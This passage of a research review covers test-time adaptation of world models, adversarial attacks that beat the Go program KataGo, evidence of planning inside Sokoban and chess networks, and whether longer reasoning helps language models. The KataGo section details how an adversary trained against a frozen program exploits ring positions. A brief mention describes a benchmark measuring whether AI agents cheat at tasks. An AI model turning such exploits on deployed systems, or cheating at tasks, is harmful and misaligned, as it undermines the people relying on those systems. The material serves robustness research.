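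The benefit of updating the model depended on what had changed. In a maze where the agent became lighter or lost speed faster, the original planner already did well. With one planning method, its success rate was 82.7% under normal physics and 77.3% under either change. Updating raised success by at most a few points, which is within the variation between test runs. The original planner may have done well because the model's input includes the last three frames, from which it can infer some of the new physics. Unfamiliar maze layouts were harder, and the original model succeeded only 53.3% of the time. The standard update raised this to 66%, and updating an earlier layer of the predictor raised it to 78.7%.

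Updating also compensates for limited training data. A model trained on 1,000 runs with a single block shape succeeded in 28.1% of tests on familiar shapes without updates and 60.8% with them. A model trained on sixteen times as many runs reached only 43.5% without updates. So a higher success rate after updating doesn't show that the update corrected failures caused by a shift, because some of those failures were present before the shift.

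*Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026) points out a weakness in learning only from the agent's own actions. The model may come to predict the results of those actions perfectly while remaining wrong about the actions that would reach the goal, which the planner never tries because the model rates them poorly. The paper's method, OpTTA, still fits the model to what happened, but adds a second term to the update that nudges the model towards predicting that the candidate plans will get close to the goal.

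If the model's optimistic prediction is right, the agent reaches the goal, and if it is wrong, the agent gets data that correct the model. Reversing the sign of the optimism term made the model pessimistic, and planning was then worse than AdaJEPA's in both tasks where this was tried. All of these experiments were run in simulation, where a failed attempt does no damage. On a real robot, testing an optimistic prediction could break something.

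The table gives the results when the update could change only the predictor. The world model in the last three rows is called temporal straightening because its training encourages latent states to follow straighter paths.

| Task and world model | What changed | No shift, no updates | Shift, no updates | Shift, AdaJEPA | Shift, OpTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, LeWM | Appearance | 80.0% | 58.5% | 62.4% | 68.5% |
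| Robot arm reaching, LeWM | Appearance | 98.4% | 52.8% | 60.3% | 70.8% |
| Two rooms, LeWM | Appearance | 93.6% | 61.0% | 57.6% | 57.2% |
| Push-T, DINO-WM | Appearance | 76.7% | 45.3% | 57.1% | 58.8% |
| Push-T, temporal straightening | Colour of objects | – | 38.1% | 40.8% | 55.2% |
| Pushing new shapes, temporal straightening | Shape, and so contact | – | 34.7% | 55.2% | 58.3% |
| Maze, temporal straightening | Mass or damping | – | 85.6% | 87.6% | 89.2% |

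The appearance changes in the first four rows include blur, noise, darkness and altered contrast. Mete and colleagues set the severity of these changes based on how well the original model performed under them, so the size of the initial drop is partly their choice. In the reaching task, OpTTA recovered about two fifths of the performance lost to the shift, and AdaJEPA about a sixth. In the two-room task, both methods reduced performance further, and the researchers don't know why. Across all eight settings tested this way, the average gain was 13.5 percentage points for OpTTA and 6.9 for AdaJEPA.

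### When the dynamics change and stay changed

AdaJEPA and OpTTA discard their updates after each attempt. *JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) kept them and tested this approach on eight changes in dynamics across four simulated tasks. One change rotated the agent's actions, so that a command moved the pusher in a different direction from the one the model had learned. The images, the task and the scoring stayed the same.

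On a scale from 0 to 1, the original planner averaged 0.267. After up to 500 attempts under the new dynamics, the updated planner's best average was 0.678, and its prediction error had fallen by 83%. On six of the eight changes, the updated planner came close to or slightly exceeded a model trained from scratch on 3,000 runs under the new dynamics.

Zhang's team also gave a PPO policy the same 500 attempts to adapt. The planner did better on all eight changes, even though only the PPO policy received the true reward. In one version of the two-room task, one PPO run never left the first room, another found the doorway after about 350 attempts, and a third found it within 50. The planner has to relearn only what its actions do, because its measure of success still applies, whereas the PPO policy has to discover by trial and error which actions now earn reward. This is the closest these studies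 come to directly comparing an amortized policy with a search-based one after the same shift, but it doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because the two agents also differ in how they trained and what they learn from.

### A wrong model that moves the goal

In *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated what test-time training changes in a model's predictions. They stopped a block-pushing simulator at many points, tried nine different actions from each state, and compared each outcome with the model's prediction. This let them split the error into an offset $b$ shared by all actions and a remainder $d(a)$ that depends on the action.

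One might expect the offset to be harmless, because it doesn't alter the predicted differences between actions. But suppose a block should end up at the 10 cm mark, and three possible pushes would leave it at 8, 9 and 10 cm. A model that always predicts 2 cm too far expects 10, 11 and 12 cm. The planner picks the push that seems to land exactly on the mark, and the block stops at 8 cm. A planner with a perfect model and a goal of 8 cm would have done the same. In general, if $z^{+}(a)$ is the true outcome and $g$ the goal,

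$$\lVert \hat z(a) - g \rVert = \lVert z^{+}(a) + d(a) - (g - b) \rVert,$$

so a shared error of $b$ has the same effect as moving the goal from $g$ to $g-b$.

Researchers tested the offset, the part of AdaJEPA's correction that was the same for all actions, on its own. The offset accounted for 43–79% of the original model's error, depending on the shape of the block.

| Model used for planning | Familiar shape | New shape |
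|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.7% | 24.7% |
| With AdaJEPA's updates to the predictor | 82.7% | 47.3% |
| The same updates without the shared correction | 47.3% | 22.7% |
| Original model plus only the shared correction | 76.7% | 48.0% |
| Original model plus a shared correction from the previous attempt | 45.3% | 16.0% |

The shared correction alone produced 91% of the improvement, and without it the improvement disappeared. AdaJEPA had mostly moved the goal back to its correct position. It hardly improved the model's predictions of how the outcomes of different actions would differ. Improving those predictions took experience from many attempts.

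This result complicates the distinction between the two kinds of failure. In a single run, the agent carefully pushes the block to the wrong place and stops, which looks like goal misgeneralization. The apparent goal is fairly stable during the run because the offset changes slowly within an attempt. But the correction needed in the next attempt is nearly unrelated to the last one, so reusing an old correction did more harm than good, and the agent has no single wrong goal across many runs. The cause is also a mistaken prediction, which the agent can detect by watching where the block goes. If it had instead learned the goal of putting the block at 8 cm, watching the block would never reveal the problem.

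Keeping old corrections hurt here, though it was very useful in the experiments by Zhang's team. There the dynamics changed only once, so corrections from one attempt still applied to the next. Niu and colleagues combined the two approaches, using one set of updates that resets after each attempt and another that builds up slowly. On the new shape, after 100 earlier attempts, this raised the success rate to 77.3%.

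In another test, the simulator rotated a robot arm's horizontal commands by 60 degrees. A learned policy proposes movements for this arm, and a world model predicts which commands will produce them. The rotation reduced success on a puzzle task from 79.3% to 8.7%. AdaJEPA raised it to 30%, and the combined method raised it to 50%. When the angle changed at every attempt and the arm was also worn, the combined method reached only 30.7%. Changes to mass and damping had only a mild effect in the maze, so knowing that a change is a "dynamics shift" gives little indication of how much performance will fall.

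### Planners that have to learn their goal

In nearly all these experiments, the planner receives the correct goal, usually as a picture. When it fails, the likely cause is that it misreads the scene or mispredicts the effects of its actions, so these are mostly capability failures. They are good evidence that search can fail through incompetence, but they provide little evidence about whether a planner will competently pursue a wrong objective, because the planner is given its goal instead of having to learn it.

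The goal picture is correct, but the encoder has learned which scenes count as close to it. A new background might cause the encoder to place a different arrangement of the block near the goal, and the planner would then plan toward that arrangement. Success rates can't show whether this happened, because they don't record where the block ended up in the failed runs or whether it was the same wrong place each time.

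Zhao studied planners that use a learned model to generate their own intermediate targets. The model sometimes generates targets that the agent can't reach from its current state, or can't reach at all. Most of the planners pursued these targets anyway, and often behaved erratically. Training a separate network to reject impossible targets improved performance considerably. Although a learned component supplied the wrong targets, the result was mostly incompetence, because even a skilled agent can't reach an impossible target.

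The planner in JEPA-TTT comes closer to what is needed because it uses a network trained to predict the task's score from images, rather than a picture of the goal. Zhang and colleagues froze this network and kept the scoring the same so that any improvement had to come from better predictions of what actions do. They say the method isn't designed for changes in reward. None of these studies of latent world models trained a planner's reward or goal model on situations where two goals coincided and then separated the goals.

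Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run with the same equipment. The researchers could train the scoring network on scenes where the correct position for the block is always next to a coloured marker, then move the marker and change the dynamics. If the network had learned to score closeness to the marker, updating the predictor should bring the block to the marker more reliably, while the true score stayed low. This would test Ngo and colleagues' claim that a better world model can worsen goal misgeneralization. The closest large-scale example is in Go, where programs such as KataGo search with a learned value network and an opponent can look for positions that the network misjudges.

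## Adversarial tests of Go programs with and without search

Testers can run KataGo, an open-source Go program far stronger than any human player, with and without search while keeping its neural network the same. This comparison was mostly missing from the experiments with learned world models. The network can choose a move in a single pass, as an amortized policy, or guide a Monte Carlo tree search of any size. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) varied the amount of search while an opponent looked for positions that KataGo would misplay.

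KataGo learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did. Its search is measured in visits per move, where one visit is roughly one simulation. The researchers estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human above about 128 visits.

### Training an opponent against a frozen program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Connected stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

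The researchers froze KataGo, the "victim", so that it could no longer learn, and trained a much smaller network, the "adversary", by playing it against the victim. They trained the adversary only on its own moves because they wanted it to exploit the victim rather than imitate it. An ordinary Go program's search models the opponent as playing like the program itself. The adversary's search instead used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. The adversary could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights.

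The adversary started with random weights and would have lost almost every game to the full-strength program. The researchers therefore trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

The first adversary beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It secured one corner, left stones scattered elsewhere, and won when KataGo passed too early. Under the rules of the test, KataGo got no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, it predicted an average win by about 134 points, but it lost by 86 one move later.

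Some observers suggested that KataGo was following the human custom of agreeing to remove hopeless stones before counting. In that case it would, in a sense, have had the wrong goal, because it was playing to win under different rules. But the researchers had switched off KataGo's features for human-style play, and its training had included the rules used in the test.

A little search was enough to stop this attack. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits per move, and the attack no longer worked at 32 visits. The researchers also wrote a patch that prevents KataGo from passing while it has legal moves outside its own secure territory. With the patch, KataGo won all 1,000 games against this adversary.

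### Capturing a ring of stones

The researchers then repeated the training against the patched program. The new adversary found a different weakness, which involves a cyclic position, one where a group of stones loops around and connects to itself. A typical game goes like this:

1. The adversary places a small group that seems to be dead.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and its surrounding stones join into a ring.
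3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
4. KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late, and the adversary captures the ring and wins.

For most of a game like this, KataGo's value network typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189 with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find.

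David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts the same liberties several times as information passes around the ring, and so rates the group as much safer than it is. The researchers tested whether the ring shape matters by changing a stone or two to break it. The best move and the safety of every group stayed the same, but the evaluations of many versions of KataGo changed greatly. This suggests that the shape contributes to the error, but it doesn't establish that repeated counting is the reason.

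The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public server, where it played over 2,300 games. It beats KataGo only because it steers the game into positions that KataGo misjudges. People can learn to do the same. The team's expert studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that was then the strongest on the server.

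### Win rates with more search

The researchers tested the cyclic attack on KataGo both with the passing patch and without it.

| Visits per move | Passing patch | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | On | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Off | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | On | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Off | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Off | 50 | 72% |

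The patch made little difference, so the attack doesn't depend on it. Search helped, but the last two rows give only a rough idea of how much, because they represent 41 and 36 wins and a difference of five games could easily be chance. The program with 10 million visits also ran 1,024 search threads, which tends to weaken play for a given number of visits. Even so, the adversary won most of its games against that program, whose search would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

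These rates show how badly KataGo can do when someone deliberately looks for its errors, not how it performs under ordinary distribution shift. The adversary had played about a million training games to find positions that KataGo misjudges, and such rings are rare in normal play. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, no one had exploited this weakness.

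The adversary had also trained against search, playing victims that used up to 131,072 visits per move. Less than halfway through its training, it consistently beat the network without search but won almost no games against the network with 4,096 visits. It succeeded against search later, after it had learned to set traps that took more moves to close. Search therefore protected well against attacks developed on the amortized policy, but much less against an opponent that had trained to beat search.

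To see how search helps, the expert took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. He found the last position in each game that KataGo could still have won, and the team then had KataGo search those positions with more visits. KataGo chose a winning move in two of the positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000.

The fully trained adversary left KataGo in harder positions. The team took five of these from games where KataGo searched with a million visits, then had it search each position with a billion. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. When the adversary beat KataGo at 10 million visits, KataGo made the decisive mistake an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves in games where it searched less.

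The number of moves before the capture matters because the value network rates most positions leading up to it as safe. The network rates the position as lost only when a simulation goes past the capture, which removes the ring from the board. Suppose KataGo runs 1,000 simulations after a losing move. If 990 of them stop before the capture and are rated +0.98, while 10 go past it and are rated −1, the average is still 0.96. Once the search finds the capture, it will examine that line more often, but low priors on the opponent's best moves can delay this.

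### What kind of failure this is

KataGo's search uses the exact rules of Go as its world model and scores finished games by their true result. Its errors come from the learned network that guides the search and rates unfinished games. Unlike KataGo, the image-based planners also had to learn their world models.

The failure is closer to a capability failure than to goal misgeneralization, but KataGo's play is still mostly coherent. It builds a large lead over most of the board before losing the ring of stones, and its moves elsewhere have an obvious purpose. It also makes the same kind of mistake in game after game, so someone who knows about the weakness can predict its behaviour.

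Further search often leads KataGo to save the ring, because the simulations reach positions where the loss is clear. This counts against the argument that KataGo has a wrong goal because its search looks for positions that its value network rates highly, and a high rating is only a proxy for winning. If KataGo's goal were to build rings rather than to win, looking further ahead would help it build them more reliably.

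This correction depends on the rules of Go, which determine the correct result at the end of every game. A planner that has learned its reward from examples has no such check. KataGo is therefore good evidence that search can fail because of a mistaken evaluation, but little evidence about planners that have to learn what counts as success.

### Attempts to train the weakness away

From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play training games started from positions in the cyclic attack. By May 2023, the network beat the original adversary in about 94% of games even without search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings of stones.

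Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and tried two further defences. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The second was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that this design might cause the weakness.

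The table gives the win rates of adversaries that the researchers trained specifically against each program.

| Program | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

All of these adversaries captured rings, although the rings differed in size, shape and position. A person would hardly notice the differences, and an amateur could defend against any of the attacks. The programs learned to resist the attacks they were trained on, but they resisted new variations poorly.

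The rows don't reliably rank the defences, because the adversaries also differed. The May 2024 version of KataGo had trained on more attack positions than the December 2023 version, yet it lost more often. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the adversary trained against the earlier version had settled on a narrow attack that was hard to improve. The newer adversary won 35% of games against the earlier version at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the older adversary.

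Another attack, the "gift attack", does not involve rings. KataGo gives up two stones in a situation where it would need to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, and far fewer when KataGo searched more. KataGo's developer then added positions from this attack and from the latest cyclic one to its training. By May 2024, the gift adversary won none of 200 games, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Further training of an older adversary then produced the one that won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Training that adversary, including its earlier versions, took about 9% as much computation as training KataGo.

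Nine rounds of adversarial training made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. With equal search, the original won 66% of its games against the hardened version. At 512 visits, the hardened version also lost 81% of its games to an adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. The adversary won only 4% when the hardened version used 4,096 visits, so the combination of extra training and search gave some protection.

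The vision transformer result makes it unlikely that the convolutional design alone causes the problem, though the transformer program was weaker than KataGo and had trained for much less time. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause. A program that plays only itself may never face an opponent who tries to surround a ring, so it can keep misjudging rings through millions of games. If they are right, the network's blind spot comes from the range of situations in its training, as the CoinRun agent's wrong goal did.

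The robustness of current Go programs is uncertain because the team did not test the larger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing in May 2024. *CheatBench* (2026), which measures whether AI agents cheat at assigned tasks, uses a KataGo opponent with the same network design as the May 2024 version, but it doesn't test the cyclic attack. A newer version may resist the known attacks, but the only convincing test would be to train a new adversary against it.

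## What inspection of trained networks shows

KataGo clearly searches, because its developers built search into it. A network trained without built-in search may apply a learned mapping or may have learned to plan. Its behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which, so researchers have looked inside such networks.

Researchers inspect trained networks mainly with probes and interventions. A probe is a simple model trained to predict something, such as where the agent will go later, from the network's internal activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not be using it. To test whether it is, researchers change the activations and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

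### A Sokoban player that stalls for time

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. It can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The most closely studied player is a network design called DRC (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM), which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. DRC is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal memory from one step to the next, and it runs its three layers three times before each move.

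In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a DRC network on 900,000 puzzles, each with four boxes on a 10×10 board. The training was model-free, and the network had no built-in search.

The agent still behaves as if it plans. Making it wait for six steps at the start of a puzzle raised its success rate by 4.7 percentage points. With the wait, it solved about 6.9% of levels for the first time and failed about 2.2% that it had solved before. The gain was larger on puzzles with long solutions. Without the wait, the agent tended to push its first box onto a target too early and block the others. A policy that only looked up a stored answer would not benefit from seeing the same image six more times.

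The agent also takes extra time without being made to. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its score by 0.1 points. The six-step wait removed about three quarters of these early circles. When the researchers trained a version that could stand still for a smaller penalty, it replaced many of its circles with standing still.

### Reading the plan and changing it

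In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on another DRC network. One probe predicted, for every square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Each prediction used only the activations at that square, yet together the predicted pushes usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In the network that Taufeeque's team studied, a similar probe predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

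To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels for the agent's own path and another 200 for a box's path, each with a short solution and a long one. They changed the activations to represent the short route as never used and the start of the long route as planned. When they did this in the last layer, the long route was taken in 98.8% of cases for the agent's own path and 80.6% for a box's path. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

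Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on difficult standard levels, trying to redirect a box at arbitrary moments. The box went the way they chose in 49.3% of cases on average. The rate rose to 82.5% when they counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. The gap is probably due to the many redirections that would trap a box, which the network seems less likely to follow. When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it instead, so it was still working out its route as it played.

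### Paths that grow from both ends

A later study found out how the network builds its routes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the 96 channels of the network's memory, each of which is a grid of numbers laid over the board. They identified 59 as "path channels". A high number in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. The network fills these channels using kernels, small sets of learned weights that it applies at every square:

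1. **Start.** Some kernels respond to boxes and targets and mark short pieces of path beside them.
2. **Extension.** Others copy each mark to the next square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. **Pruning.** Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so that another route can develop.
4. **Selection.** If a box has two possible routes, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

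The researchers tested the pruning step on a level where the first path runs into a wall. When they turned the negative numbers at the wall into positive ones, the network planned a route straight through it. In another test, repeatedly erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for erasing the other 37 channels. Four more networks, trained from different random seeds, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels.

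The extension kernels encode which square a push leads to, so they amount to part of a world model, which the network learned from reward alone.

### Boards larger than any in training

The network's output layer accepts only a 10×10 grid, so the original network can't act on a larger board. In 2024 Taufeeque's team replaced this layer with a simpler one that estimates the next move from each square and combines the estimates. The network then solved a 13×17 level without further training.

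That level was one of the better results. On a public collection of puzzles, the modified network solved 221 of 486 levels that fit within the original size, 38 of 203 with one side longer than 10, and 64 of 484 with both sides longer than 10. Some of the failures may come from the new output layer, which agreed with the old one on only about 78% of moves in medium-difficulty levels. Many of the puzzles are also harder than those in training.

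A cleaner test used zig-zag corridors, which are simple to solve but get longer as the board grows. The network solved every one on boards up to 15×15 but failed on boards 16×16 and larger, however much thinking time it had.

The 2025 study found that this happens because activations in the path channels fade as a path gets longer. On a 40×40 board, the plan didn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the network's memory, including the path kernels, by a constant. With a factor of 1.2, the network solved zig-zags up to 25×25. According to the paper's main text, a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40×40 level, but according to an appendix, the factor was 1.2 and the network got stuck in a loop at 1.4.

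A hypothetical example shows why the factor must be neither too small nor too large. Suppose a path signal keeps 80% of its strength at each square. About 11% is left after 10 squares, which is enough to guide a box on a small board, but only about 0.01% is left after 40. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the share kept at each square to 96%, which leaves about 20% after 40 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the signal grows, and negative signals may no longer be able to erase a bad path. The real network limits the size of its activations, but it also failed to discard wrong routes when the factor was too large.

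The network therefore fails on large boards for two reasons: its output layer has a fixed size, and its path signals are too weak for long distances. Neither involves the goal or the rules of the game, which the repaired network still followed. This is a capability failure in a planner. Extra thinking time couldn't correct it because the signals faded before the two ends of the path could meet.

The network can also get stuck on a board of the usual size. In one training level, the agent put a box on a target, then replaced it with a second box. Although each push served a recognisable purpose, the agent kept swapping the two boxes and never finished the level.

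### Whether the network scores its plans

Whether this counts as search depends on how the network handles competing plans. Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on them. They saw the network abandon routes that turned out to be blocked and reassign boxes to different targets. This suggests evaluation, but their evidence for it consists of examples.

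In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque's team use the word "search" only for generating several plans, scoring them and taking the best. They found no sign that the network did this, but had low confidence in that conclusion. They couldn't find a separate value for each plan in the activations. The thinking time the network needed for a level was also unrelated to how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, took to solve it. The network might still score plans in some way they didn't look for.

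Their 2025 paper describes something closer to scoring. Rival routes compete through the strength of their activations, which rise near targets and fall near obstacles, much as a value estimate would. They therefore call the network a mesa-optimizer. This claim is stronger than the CoinRun evidence allowed, but it depends on counting the competition between routes as optimization.

The competition between routes also follows a slightly wrong objective. The training reward penalizes every step, so shorter routes earn more, but the activations don't record a route's length. The network usually picks the shorter route only because its two ends meet sooner. The researchers separated length from time to completion by starting the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three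 squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter.

"First to connect" is therefore a proxy objective that researchers have found inside a learned planner. It is harmless, since six extra pushes reduce the score by 0.6 points while solving the level earns 10. The researchers had to edit the network's memory to expose it. But it shows that a network can plan by a criterion that differs from its reward and still do well throughout training.

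A network may also have more than one goal. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that steers a mouse through mazes, often to the corner where the cheese was during training. The paper describes several goal signals in the network whose influence depends on the context. Such a network resembles the lander's list of cases more than a planner with one fixed objective.

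### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that, like AlphaZero, combines a network with tree search. Its policy network is trained to predict the results of Leela's own searches. The network plays strongly even without search, choosing a move in a single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the network looks ahead during that pass.

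In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. A network that looks ahead should represent h4 as important before it plays the knight move. The researchers changed each puzzle slightly so that the best move was different, ran the network on the changed position, and copied the activations for one square into a run on the original. Copying the activations for the square of White's second move (h4 in this puzzle) had an average effect like lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the first move's square and the one they had changed, the most influential square had an effect like a drop from 50% to 37%.

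The network also has a component that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers, greatly reduced the network's preference for the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could predict the player's move after next with 92% accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network failed, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced the effect up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, though the signal at that distance was weak. The effect varied greatly with the type of position. Disrupting the squares of one line of play often made the network switch to another good line, which suggests it considers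 more than one. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes the Leela and Sokoban findings as specific to their tasks and limited to a fixed horizon.

Even when the look-ahead works, the network may not play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", stopping at an earlier layer would have produced the winning move, but the final output was a different move. They repeated the 2024 study's tests on these puzzles and found the look-ahead working much as it does in puzzles the network solves.

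The winning move in these puzzles is usually part of a sacrifice, but in 68.3% of them the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favour safe play. Steering the activations against that preference recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. It also raised the solve rate on a broader set of puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network then failed some puzzles it had previously solved. The researchers don't know how the network implements the preference, and they tested the steering on only one network.

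The preference for safety presumably helped Leela in ordinary games, where sacrifices seldom win. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put 93.1% of its visits on the winning move, so the training objective isn't at fault. The network's own value estimate also favoured the position after the winning move in 97% of cases. The network had therefore computed the right move, but a preference learned from more typical positions overrode it. This is a little like the competition between planning and habit that neuroscientists propose for the brain, but within a single network.

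An observer who saw only the chosen move might conclude that the network can't calculate. External search usually corrects the error, but the engine needs more of it than it would if it took its priors from the second-to-last layer.

### A matter of degree

Taufeeque and colleagues list four things a search algorithm needs. Comparing the Sokoban network with two clearer cases shows why the network is hard to classify.

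| What search needs | Lander with a list of cases | DRC network | Monte Carlo tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to represent states | The colour and direction of the ground | Squares of the board | Positions in a tree |
| A model of what actions do | None | Kernels that move a path by one square | The rules of the game, or a learned model |
| A rule for what to explore next | None | Extend all paths at once, straight lines first | Priors and average ratings |
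| A way to choose between plans | None | The strongest path suppresses its rivals | Visit counts |

The DRC network has a partial version of all four, all learned in training. How it fails after a shift depends on which part the shift affects. Long corridors overstretched the paths, while in the chess puzzles the look-ahead still worked but the final choice was wrong.

Networks also differ in how much they compute when choosing an action. Taufeeque's team also trained a feedforward network on Sokoban, and a probe could read a long plan from it. But this network computes its plan from scratch in one pass at each step and can't refine it by waiting. It solved 59% of medium-difficulty levels, while the DRC network solved 77%. The DRC network improves its plan when it has more time, but its success rate falls slightly beyond about 16 extra steps. By contrast, KataGo's tree search was still finding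 better moves after hundreds of thousands of visits.

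## Does longer reasoning help language models on unfamiliar problems?

The Sokoban network solved more puzzles when it was given a few extra computation steps, but further steps soon stopped helping. Language models can compute for far longer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, sometimes thousands of words, before it answers. If this working is a form of search, it should help most on problems unlike those in training, where a stored answer is least likely to fit.

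### Search written out in words

Suppose someone asks a reasoning model for two numbers that add up to 13 and multiply to 36. The model might write that 5 and 8 have the right sum but multiply to 40, then try 4 and 9 and confirm that they work. The text shows candidates being tried, checked and replaced, much as in a tree search.

*Tree of Thoughts* (2023) describes a system in which a language model writes and rates partial solutions, while an ordinary search algorithm keeps them in a tree and controls when to look ahead and when to backtrack. A reasoning model writes one long text without such an algorithm, with no guarantee that it covers the possibilities. Asked for two numbers that add up to 13 and multiply to 36, it may try 5 and 8 twice, propose 3 and 12 although they add up to 15, or stop before it gets to 4 and 9. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) reports all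 these kinds of error and describes reasoning models as wandering through possible solutions instead of exploring them systematically.

Each step of a language model's reasoning is amortized. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes each one in a single pass through a fixed network. That network also determines which candidate to try, whether to check it and when to stop. It learned this procedure in training, often through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The procedure is far from optimal. For every model and task it examined, *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) found rare lines of reasoning that were both shorter and more accurate than the model's usual output.

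Written reasoning is a partial search in which every part is learned. KataGo's search uses the exact rules of Go, whereas a language model checks its reasoning with the same network that produced it. The model may solve a new problem by combining familiar steps in a new order. But if something about the problem leads the network to choose the wrong steps, the search will go wrong too.

### Samples, length and outside checks

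"Test-time compute" covers several ways of using computation to produce an answer. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists the number of samples, reasoning steps, search depth, rounds of verification and tool calls. For unfamiliar problems, it is important to distinguish between sampling more answers, reasoning longer about one answer, and checking answers against something outside the model.

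If a model answers correctly with probability $p$, the chance that $k$ independent attempts include at least one correct answer is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently has a $p = 0.1$ chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 88%. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) cites a study in which each doubling of the number of attempts improved performance by about the same amount.

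A user needs one answer, though, so the system must choose among the attempts. Suppose 30% of attempts are correct, 40% share the same mistake, and the rest are scattered. A majority vote over enough attempts will almost always select the mistake. Given ten attempts, an outside check that recognises correct answers, such as a reliable set of tests for a computer program, would find one 97% of the time. If a shift has reduced $p$, the chance that an attempt is correct, to zero, neither method helps.

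The quality of outside information also matters when a model learns from it during use. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes an experiment on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which a few solved examples show a hidden rule. Briefly retraining a model on each puzzle's examples helped it solve more puzzles. When the examples were given wrong answers and everything else stayed the same, the improvement disappeared and accuracy was 2%.

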